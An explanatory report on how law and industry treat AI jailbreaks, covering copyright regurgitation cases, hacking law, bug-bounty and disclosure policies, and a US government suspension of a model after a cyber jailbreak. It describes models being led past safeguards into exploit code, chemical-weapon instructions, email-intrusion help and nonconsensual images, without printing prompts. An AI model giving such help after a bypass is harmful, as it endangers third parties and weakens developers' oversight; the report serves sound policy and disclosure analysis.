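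The Times gave up its contributory infringement claim against OpenAI after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). The Court had held that a company is not liable merely for knowing about its customers' infringement and contributing to it, but must have intended the infringement. In August 2026, Judge Stein permanently dismissed the news publishers' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by users, according to the same site's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

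*Cox* gives developers more reason to describe a copy as the user's act. Before the ruling, a developer that won that argument could still owe money for knowingly helping the user infringe. Now it will usually owe nothing for that copy under American copyright law, unless it intended users to infringe.

In September 2026 both sides asked Judge Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the important facts are undisputed. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) gives figures for how often OpenAI's models repeat the publishers' work, which the company calls "regurgitation."

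| What the experts examined | Amount | What they found, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A sample of real ChatGPT conversations | 20 million | 24 word-for-word repetitions |
| Answers to prompts about 710 randomly chosen works | More than 68,000 | None |
| "Adversarial" prompts aimed at 19 works | More than 9,400 | On average, 2.3% of each work's content |
| The publishers' own attempts to force repetition | More than 250 million prompts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, averaging under 4.4% of each |

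These figures support OpenAI's claim that people rarely get news articles this way. Even so, 24 repetitions in 20 million conversations would be about 1,200 per billion, and more than a billion people use OpenAI's models each week. OpenAI has also added a filter that blocks repetition, which can reduce the count without changing what a model has memorised. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million output logs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

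OpenAI's own expert ran the adversarial tests in the third row. He was trying to make the models recite articles, using techniques that OpenAI said "no ordinary user would conceive of". Nobody would call him a hacker, because OpenAI had hired him. The difference between him and the Times's consultant is permission, which is also the main concern of hacking law.

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* still describes the newspaper's prompting as "a clear misuse of our products." Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reported that two years after making the accusation, OpenAI was still asking the court for the prompts behind Exhibit J and for the consultant's testimony.

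The central dispute is now over fair use. The Justice Department has backed OpenAI, and a trial could follow in 2027, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that on 2 November 2026 the parties were still waiting for Judge Stein's decision.

### Munich: a simple question is not an attack

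A German court has ruled more directly on who makes the copy. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT for each song's lyrics by title, then for the chorus or a particular verse. They had turned off web search, so the lyrics had to come from the model.

OpenAI argued that users were responsible, because the chatbot produces lyrics only when someone asks for them. The Munich Regional Court disagreed in November 2025, saying in a statement, "The defendants, not the users, are responsible for this" (Euronews, 2025).

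In the full judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), LG München I asked who controlled the copying. OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and trained them until they memorised the lyrics. The lawyers' prompts were simple and did not supply the lyrics. The court therefore did not treat the user as the copier merely for setting off the copying with a prompt.

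OpenAI compared its models to online services that record radio programmes on request. German courts treat the customer of such a service as the one who makes the recording, because the service only provides the equipment. The judges rejected the comparison because a recorder has no influence on what the station plays, whereas OpenAI's models had largely determined what appeared on the screen.

However, developers may still have a defense. The court wrote that control might pass to the user if the user *provokes* the output, but it did not say how much provocation that would take. GEMA's lawyers put some of their questions to custom versions of ChatGPT with instructions describing it as an expert that knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them in full, and the court still considered the prompts simple. The Times's method is harder to classify because its prompts contained part of the text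 and, if OpenAI's count is right, it took far more attempts than GEMA's lawyers would have needed.

OpenAI might still have been liable in Munich if a user had provoked the output. The court also held that the lyrics memorised in the model were an unlawful copy, whatever anyone typed later. On that reasoning, a jailbreak could reveal a copy for which the developer was already liable.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and held it liable for damages. The judgment is not final, because the case has gone to a higher court in Munich. It also concerns copyright, so it doesn't decide who is responsible for instructions on breaking into an email account. But its test suits that case well too, because the user's responsibility depends on what he did to get the answer, and not every prompt counts as an attack.

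### When does a permitted user become an intruder?

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It covers people who access a computer without authorisation, and people who exceed their authorisation by obtaining information they are not entitled to. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under the Act, and victims can sue if they meet certain conditions, such as losing at least $5,000 within a year.

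The leading case on exceeding authorisation is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He used his own valid login, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to obtain that information from the database, even though his reason was improper.

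The majority described access as a gate that is either up or down. A person exceeds authorisation by entering a part of the computer that is closed to them, such as another department's files, but not by using an open part for a forbidden purpose. The justices warned that otherwise an employee who sent a personal email from a work computer might be committing a federal crime.

Applying *Van Buren* to chatbots takes some inference because the case did not involve AI. A customer with a ChatGPT account has permission to send prompts and receive answers. If he rewords a refused question and gets an answer, he is using the same account to reach the same model, and he has not opened anyone else's files. The usage policy restricts what he may ask, much as the police department restricted what Van Buren could search for. On this reading, an ordinary jailbreak breaks a contract but is not hacking.

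A developer could reply that the chatbot's refusal is a gate, and that Van Buren met no such refusal when he used the database. It could add that a gate doesn't have to be strong, since somebody who guesses that a stranger's password is "1234" has still entered without permission. The Supreme Court also left open whether a gate has to be technical or can be a contract or policy.

The developer's argument has some force, but comparing a refusal to a password assumes what the developer needs to prove. A refusal limits what customers can get from a chatbot they are already allowed to use, so it doesn't control entry as a password does. The argument would be much stronger if the prompt made the chatbot reveal data from a part of the system closed to the user, such as another customer's files. EchoLeak, which could have let an outsider extract a company's documents from Copilot, would fit the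 Act far better than a request for a forbidden recipe.

A jailbreaker who opens a new account after OpenAI has expressly barred him may take a greater legal risk than he did with the jailbreak. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Act, but that Power Ventures acted without authorisation when it kept accessing Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop.

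The example of the man who read his former partner's email shows where the line between breaking terms of use and hacking probably falls. He broke the chatbot's terms of use when he got past its refusal. Logging in to her account without permission is the kind of conduct hacking law is meant to punish, and it would be just as unlawful if he had found the instructions in a library book.

### The exemption that researchers asked for

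The exemption that phone owners received in 2010 was from a different law, section 1201 of the copyright statute, which bans getting around access controls. AI researchers worried that the ban might apply to them too, since the software behind a chatbot is also copyrighted.

AI researchers asked for an exemption from the DMCA's anti-hacking rules to study the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, this included studying how systems produce biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing content. The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024.

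Perlmutter accepted that the research was important but found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office as saying that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

The refusal was therefore better for researchers than it sounded. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* reads the decision as confirming that using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection does not by itself violate section 1201. The Center is an advocacy group, and a court could disagree with the Office. But the group's reading fits the reason Perlmutter gave, since researchers don't need an exemption from section 1201 if they aren't violating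 it.

Researchers could still have their accounts suspended, the problem that had led many of them to ask for an exemption from copyright law. A footnote in Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) quotes one team that ran only a small experiment because repeated jailbreak attempts risked getting its account suspended. An exemption could not have forced a company to keep the account open. Some companies have promised legal protection to researchers who follow their rules, but the companies decide what those rules are.

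OpenAI has also benefited from a narrow reading of section 1201. The publisher Ziff Davis accused it of ignoring robots.txt, a file in which a website asks automated programs to stay away from certain pages. Judge Stein rejected the claim because such a file does not control access, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025). A chatbot's refusal does more than robots.txt because it withholds an answer, but a usage policy that forbids a question without stopping anyone from asking it is much like robots.txt. A developer that relies on this distinction when it collects other people's work will find it awkward to argue that its own written rules control access.

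### Stolen keys and forbidden pictures

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in Virginia over what it called a hacking scheme. It later named four of them, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as central members of a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the network used customers' stolen credentials to enter AI services, changed what the services could do, and resold access with instructions for making forbidden content. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

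In the first sentence of its announcement, Microsoft describes the defendants' tools as designed to "bypass the guardrails" of AI services, and it later presents the lawsuit as part of a fight against "AI technology misuse". A reader could easily conclude that Microsoft was suing people for jailbreaking.

In Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is based on the credentials. Microsoft says that its computers are not open to everyone, that customers must identify themselves to get access, and that the defendants gained access without authorisation. The claim would be the same if the service had no content filters.

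Microsoft says that three of the defendants got into its systems unlawfully but did not appear to have made anything that broke its terms of use. It still sued them for unauthorised access. If its allegations are true, they hacked Microsoft without misusing the AI in the sense of asking it for forbidden content. An ordinary jailbreaker, by contrast, asks for forbidden content through an account he is entitled to use.

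Microsoft also sued under section 1201, and this claim did rely partly on the safeguards. Microsoft argued that its filters were creative works, shaped by "nuanced artistic and safety considerations", and that by evading them the defendants had gained access to software they could not otherwise have reached. If a court accepted this argument on its own, even a user with a paid account could owe between $200 and $2,500 for each act of getting past a filter. That would be hard to reconcile with the Copyright Office's position two months before Microsoft first sued. The argument also seems strained, because a person who gets past a filter receives a picture from the model, not the filter's code.

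The court let Microsoft seize a website that the network relied on and issued a preliminary injunction. Such orders come early in a case and don't finally decide whether each claim is sound. The defendants allegedly stole credentials as well as evading filters, so the case is a poor guide to what would happen to someone who had only evaded filters.

| What the person does | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Section 1201 | Usage policy |
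|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords a refused question, using their own account | Probably no violation | Probably no violation | Often a breach |
| Returns after the developer has expressly barred them | Serious risk | Probably no violation | A breach |
| Uses a prompt to extract another customer's files | Probably a violation | Unclear | A breach |
| Enters with a stolen credential | A violation | Microsoft argues that it is | Beside the point; the thief had no right to be there |

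### What "hack" gets right and wrong

Programmers have long used "hack" for any clever way of making a system do something its maker did not plan, and in that sense many jailbreaks are hacks. Three of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed described their own prompting as hacking. The word becomes misleading when a speaker relies on this loose meaning but lets the audience assume the criminal one.

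OpenAI was right to imply, by calling the Times's prompting a hack, that Exhibit J took unusual effort and cannot show what typical users see. But the newspaper's consultant typed the opening of an article, which did not require breaking into anything. The consultant was more like an investigator who keeps going back to a shop until somebody sells them a counterfeit. The number of visits matters if the dispute is over how often the shop sells counterfeits, but not if the shop denies having any. "Hack" would have been the wrong word in Munich, where GEMA's lawyers asked for songs by name, which took neither unusual effort nor a break-in.

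"Hack" suits the Storm-2139 network best, since using a stolen credential to enter a computer is hacking by any definition. But even there, the word draws attention to the harm the break-in did to Microsoft and the customers whose credentials the network stole, and not to the harm the pictures did to the celebrities. A paying customer who made the same pictures by rewording his requests would have hurt the celebrities just as much, and the hacking statute would probably not apply to him.

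## How does the choice of word affect what gets reported and fixed?

A developer can fix a safeguard only if it knows the safeguard fails. Its own testers find many failures, but outsiders find others and need somewhere to report them. Software companies and outside researchers argued for decades about how such reporting should work, and part of the argument was about wording.

### From "responsible" to "coordinated"

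In the early 1990s, people who privately told a software maker about a flaw often heard nothing back. Some began to publish the details instead, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. They called this full disclosure. Publication put pressure on the maker to write a patch and let customers protect themselves in the meantime, but it also showed criminals how to break in. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and blamed it for helping the people who wrote several destructive worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers.

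Makers preferred what they called "responsible disclosure", in which the researcher tells the maker about a flaw and keeps quiet until there is a patch. Many researchers disliked the name because it implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible, even if the maker had ignored the flaw for a year. In July 2010 Google's security team complained that companies were invoking the term to put off repairs indefinitely. Days later Microsoft replaced it with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", and much of the industry followed. The new name describes something both sides do, without implying that either is irresponsible.

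Deadlines probably mattered more than the name. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has acted as a go-between since 1988, announced in 2000 that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not the maker had a patch. A company can ask for more time but cannot prevent publication. The researcher doesn't need to know which companies are affected. The centre's staff work that out, tell the companies privately, help them agree on a date and then publish an advisory.

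### Two reports to the same company

Suppose a researcher finds two problems with Claude. The first lets her read another customer's conversations. The second is a way of rewording questions that gets Claude to explain how to break into a stranger's email. Anthropic has a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Under the rules it posted in May 2026 on HackerOne, a website that runs such programmes, only the first problem is in scope.

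When someone reports a vulnerability, Anthropic promises to acknowledge the report within three business days, evaluate it promptly and repair the problem as far as is feasible. It may pay the reporter, will credit them if they wish, and supports their right to publish once the two have agreed on the timing. Anthropic also invites people to report jailbreaks by email, with enough detail to reproduce them, but it lists jailbreaks as outside the programme and words its promises about repair, credit and publication for "vulnerabilities".

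The disclosure policy that the bounty replaced already excluded "adversarial testing of our models," though it welcomed jailbreak reports by email (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI also directs jailbreak reports away from its security reporting channel. For security reports, it aims to reply within three business days and agree on a publication date with the researcher.

A rule about scope can also assign responsibility directly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has a mode that lets it edit files without asking permission each time, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Under its rules, Anthropic considers this "the responsibility of the user" who turns the mode on, and for that reason does not label it a vulnerability. That is fair to a programmer who understands the mode.

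### What the main developers accept

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers who find dangerous jailbreaks often have nowhere safe to report them. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, has found and reported jailbreaks himself. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release. Both have an interest in the outcome, since they want companies to pay for more of this work and restrict it less.

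They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have.

| Developer | Channel | Does it take jailbreaks? | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public Safety Bug Bounty | No, with case-by-case exceptions | Up to $7,500 for the problems it accepts |
| OpenAI | Private Bio Bounty | Yes, universal jailbreaks on biological risks | $50,000; applicants must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement |
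| Anthropic | Public bug bounty | No; it gives an email address instead | No payment promised |
| Anthropic | Private programme on weapons of mass destruction | Yes, universal jailbreaks | Up to $25,000 in 2025; confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | Programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Yes, from anyone | No payment; publication allowed once the timing is agreed |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form | The bounty excludes them | No payment and no way to track a report |
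| Meta | No concrete route, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave | No | None |
| SpaceXAI | Email address for model problems | The bounty excludes them | No payment promised |

Microsoft is harder to classify because Piao and colleagues do not record whether it accepted jailbreaks. They found that it had revised its AI rules more often than any other company they studied, mostly to adjust rewards, and that it published a separate severity table for AI vulnerabilities.

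Anthropic and OpenAI have both considered the subject and breadth of a bypass, not just the word "jailbreak", when deciding how to treat a report. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered money for universal jailbreaks, those that work across a wide range of forbidden requests, and called them vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000 in July, four months after excluding jailbreaks from its public safety programme.

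As an exception, OpenAI's public programme may reward other flaws that open "direct paths to user harm" and have a definite remedy (OpenAI, 2026). Read literally, the word "user" would exclude harm to the former partner whose email the man read, because she was not a user. OpenAI may not intend so narrow a reading, but someone deciding whether to write a report has only the published words.

OpenAI offers more for reports of ordinary security flaws than for reports of jailbreaks. Its safety programme pays at most $7,500, according to Quinn, while the most serious security flaws can now earn $172,000 with bonuses, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). The difference doesn't prove that OpenAI cares less about jailbreaks, because criminals also pay well for software flaws and the company has to compete with them. But it does give skilled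 researchers a financial reason to look for security flaws instead of jailbreaks.

### Legal protection and silence

Many disclosure policies contain a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. Anthropic's covers good-faith efforts "to research and disclose vulnerabilities", and Anthropic alone decides what counts as good faith. The same document puts jailbreaks out of scope, so it is unclear whether someone who reports one has any protection. OpenAI makes no promise about legal action on its general disclosure page, which refers readers to the detailed rules of its bounty programme.

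Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this uncertainty may keep researchers from reporting at all, because probing for harmful answers breaks the usage policies. Researchers are more likely to have their accounts suspended than to be sued, but a suspension may be enough to deter someone whose work depends on access to the model.

The private programmes solve part of this problem, because the company has invited the testing. In return, participants sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep what they learn secret. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI's NDA covers every prompt, answer, finding and communication. Anthropic's NDA forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's consent. Universal jailbreaks often work on more than one company's models, but it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has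 the same weakness.

Anthropic is much less secretive about other people's vulnerabilities. According to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, when its own staff find a serious flaw in somebody else's software, it aims to publish the details after 30 days, or 45 for less serious flaws, or sooner if there is a patch. In its public bounty, Anthropic promises never to stop a researcher from reporting a similar vulnerability to another company.

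Some of the difference is reasonable. Publishing a patched software flaw is mostly harmless, but a prompt that draws out instructions for a nerve agent may still work on other models, and the instructions are dangerous even if the prompt stops working. But a permanent ban also covers facts that would help no attacker, such as how many universal jailbreaks researchers found last year and how long the company took to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the agreements do more for the companies' reputations than for public safety. They note that many jailbreakers publish on X instead, which the agreements are supposed to prevent.

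Anthropic's programme for Claude Fable 5 shows that a developer can run such a programme without an NDA. It launched in the summer of 2026 with a draft scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks. Researchers may tell other affected companies what they find, and can publish after coordinating the date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that hacking is less dangerous than chemical or biological weapons. They attribute the openness to outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model over a jailbreak. Their explanation fits the timing, but Anthropic could also believe that hacking knowledge is safer to discuss because defenders need so much of it.

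### What 264 companies do

The rules of a few famous developers are weak evidence about the rest of the industry. Piao and colleagues identified 264 distinct AI companies from product lists in nine categories published by Gartner, a firm that advises companies on buying technology. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on bug-bounty websites, through search engines and on the company's own site, then collected 168 documents and sorted the passages about AI by subject. Two researchers independently classified a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely.

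Ninety-six companies, or 36% of those studied, had no discoverable way to report a flaw of any kind. Only 48, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies. Model developers did best, with 92% having some disclosure channel and about half mentioning AI.

Eleven policies took a position on jailbreaks, and three accepted them. Other problems fared very differently:

| Problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
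|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a company's model by questioning it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

With so few policies, one company changing its policy would move the acceptance rate for jailbreaks by nine percentage points, but the order is still informative. Companies readily accept reports of problems that threaten their customers' data or their own intellectual property. They are least willing to accept reports about the model's responses to users.

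Piao and colleagues also noticed that companies tended to accept a problem when their policy described it by the security goal it violated, such as unauthorised access. They tended to exclude it when the policy used what the researchers call a buzzword, such as "jailbreak", or described a harm further downstream. This is the closest available evidence that the label affects the outcome, but "unauthorised access" and "jailbreak" usually refer to different events, so companies may be responding to the events rather than the words. A fair test would be to submit the same finding to a company under both descriptions and see which one it accepted.

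The study also compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Of the about 320 incidents linked to companies in the sample, 47% involved toxic content or false information, which few policies treat as reportable. The true share may be lower, because the database relies heavily on press reports and journalists can see an offensive answer more easily than a stolen model.

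A bad answer doesn't necessarily belong in a security programme. Piao and colleagues point out that a spell-checker improves the grammar of abusive messages, and nobody could report that as a bug. But the makers of spell-checkers and databases don't promise that their products will refuse to help with abuse.

### Google's reasons, and the reply

Google has given the fullest explanation for excluding jailbreaks from its bug bounty. In the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, it argued that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session" and that it may not be feasible to prevent jailbreaks completely. It has also said that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and it relies on reporting tools inside its products instead of the bounty.

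The argument about the user's session works when someone has persuaded a chatbot to swear, but it works badly for the man who read his former partner's email, because the jailbreak harmed her even though it affected only his session.

Other companies have also said that AI problems are hard to fix. In 2023 OpenAI wrote in its bounty rules, quoted by TechTarget, that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Meta objected that it could not consistently reproduce some AI problems. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) quoted Michael Sellitto, an Anthropic executive, as saying that all models then in use were "jailbreakable to some extent".

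Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a fix can be quick, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. This doesn't fully answer Google, since the model remains open to other classes, but it does show that a report can be useful without leading to a permanent fix. Unreliability isn't a reason to refuse reports either. OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack another person's AI agent if they work at least half the time, and it could set a similar threshold for jailbreaks.

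Google's better argument is about the volume of reports. A company with many users could receive thousands of reports that its chatbot had said something rude, and someone would have to read them all. Piao and colleagues found that companies struggled to encourage AI reports without attracting many that were irrelevant to security. But a company can screen out trivial reports by asking for evidence of serious harm, as OpenAI does when it rejects reports of jailbreaks that produce only rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine.

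Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but receives no acknowledgement. Users can also fill out a separate form, where they explain why the content is illegal in their country and are warned that sending it may lead to no action. Neither tool has a place to describe a method, so while they suit someone reporting one bad answer, they are of little use to someone who has found a way to produce any number of them.

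### Would a company rather not know?

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. He received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the report without telling him, but he had no way to find out. A conventional security programme would have given him a case number and someone to ask. His case alone doesn't show how the company treats reports in general.

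Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this kind of silence may have a legal motive. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They also see evidence that developers worry about liability in OpenAI's April 2026 testimony supporting Illinois bill SB 3444, which would limit liability for mass harm. OpenAI backed away from supporting the bill after public criticism.

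OpenAI's testimony shows that it wanted protection from lawsuits, as most companies do. It isn't evidence that any developer has ignored a jailbreak report to avoid being sued, and understaffing would explain unanswered reports equally well. Ignoring reports would also be poor legal strategy, because an injured person's lawyers could ask a court to make the company hand them over.

The incentive may influence an earlier decision, whether a company opens a channel for reports at all. A developer with no suitable address for reports receives fewer of them, so it has fewer to explain later. Excluding jailbreaks from the bounty has the same effect, even if the people who wrote the exclusion were thinking only about their workload.

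### Proposals for a better system

In September 2025 two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), proposed adapting software flaw reporting for use with AI in a joint project called *From bugs to bypasses*. According to Professional Security, they suggested "Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes" and "Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes", and drew on AISI's experience of judging a public contest in attacking AI agents.

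The two bodies started from guidance the NCSC already gave to makers of ordinary software. The NCSC's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit* recommends a dedicated email address or web form, so that a report reaches whoever can fix the problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies added that an AI developer should define what counts as success, deal with known weaknesses before inviting reports, and make each report easy to track and reproduce. They warned that sorting reports could be costly and that having a programme does not make a model safe.

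Their vocabulary is an improvement because "safeguard bypass" names the part of the product that failed, even though a bypass is still something a person does. The proposal also refers to "safeguard weaknesses", a term for the flaw itself, which "jailbreak" lacks. The two bodies left harder problems open, including how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where a company uses the model, and how to handle a bypass that works on several developers' models.

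Shayne Longpre and colleagues had addressed some of these problems earlier that year in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, whether or not the flaws involve security. Developers would accept reports of a wide range of flaws and promise legal protection to researchers who follow agreed rules, and shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone affected. The researcher with two findings about Claude could then submit both on the same form without first deciding which was a vulnerability. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and others had also asked developers not to suspend the accounts of good-faith researchers, which matters more for most jailbreakers than immunity from lawsuits.

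Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make several changes immediately. NDAs should cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once there is a fix or a deadline has passed. NDAs should also let researchers inform governments and other affected companies. Developers should publish the standard by which they grade severity, because a company that boasts of surviving outside tests has a reason to grade a successful jailbreak leniently. If a researcher disputes the grade, an independent expert should be able to review it.

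In the longer term they propose a clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. It would check who was submitting reports, grade the reports by a common standard and notify all the affected developers at once under a limited embargo. It would also publish how often jailbreaks occurred and how long each developer took to fix them. Developers would pay for the rewards. This arrangement would need careful design, since a clearing house that depends on developers' money might hesitate to publish figures that embarrass them.

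The first piece of such a system already exists. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and several other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems directly to CERT/CC. This lets researchers reach an established go-between even if the developer has decided that its security team doesn't handle jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the project early-stage and note that it depends on developers choosing to respond. CERT/CC has always had the same problem with software makers, and responded by publishing after a deadline. Whether it can do the same with jailbreaks depends on how much harm publication would do.

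### Does publishing a bypass arm attackers?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticize secrecy, but they oppose publishing a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and explosives, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

How long to wait before publishing a jailbreak depends partly on whether the developer hosts the model. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own machines can update it for everyone at once. Ordinary software remains exposed until each customer installs the patch, and criminals exploit the delay. In that respect, a jailbreak of a hosted model could safely have a shorter embargo than a flaw in an office program. The opposite is true of open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. The developer cannot repair copies that people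 already have, so a published bypass may work on them for as long as anyone keeps them.

Even after a repair, someone who knows how a jailbreak worked may find a variation or try it on a competitor's model. These risks are reasons to withhold the prompt for longer, or permanently if it concerns a weapon of mass destruction, but they are much weaker reasons to conceal that the bypass existed.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Dissatisfied researchers sometimes publish in anger, as an independent researcher recently did with six Microsoft vulnerabilities, and others may sell what they find. Deployers also can't add a filter or switch models in response to a weakness they haven't heard about.

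A go-between could publish an advisory that names the model, the kind of harm, its severity and the date the developer received the report, but leaves out the prompt and the answers. An attacker would learn only that a bypass was possible, which anyone who follows the subject already assumes. A hospital or school that used the model would learn that it needed extra protection, and a developer that had done nothing for three months would have to explain the delay.

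## What happened when a government treated a jailbreak as grounds for withdrawing a model?

In June 2026, within days of the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the US government received a report of a jailbreak in the model. The government responded with export controls, which led Anthropic to switch the model off for everyone. The United States had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute.

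### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5. Both run on the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, differed only in its extra safeguards, which included classifiers (AI filters) to catch dangerous hacking.

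Researchers at Amazon soon got past Fable 5's guardrails. Using requests that resembled ordinary software maintenance, they got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reportedly told the company first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The White House then asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem, and the NSA replied that the guardrails could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026).

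On Friday 12 June, after tense phone calls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. The letter required a licence for any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, to use either model, and threatened penalties for non-compliance, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too.

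On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before.

When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But Anthropic had found in tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If those results were right, the repair made Fable 5's safeguard work as designed without making the information much harder to get.

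### Two accounts of the same bypass

Anthropic disputed the order that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning one that gets a model to give some forbidden help in specific circumstances. Anthropic said that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It also argued that treating narrow jailbreaks as grounds for withdrawal would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied that standard to every developer.

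Fortune (2026) reported that officials rejected the comparison with other models and maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. The next day, David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, gave the administration's account on X. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak of the guardrails between Fable and Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon was hard to call anything but serious. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reproduced a senior White House official's description of the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

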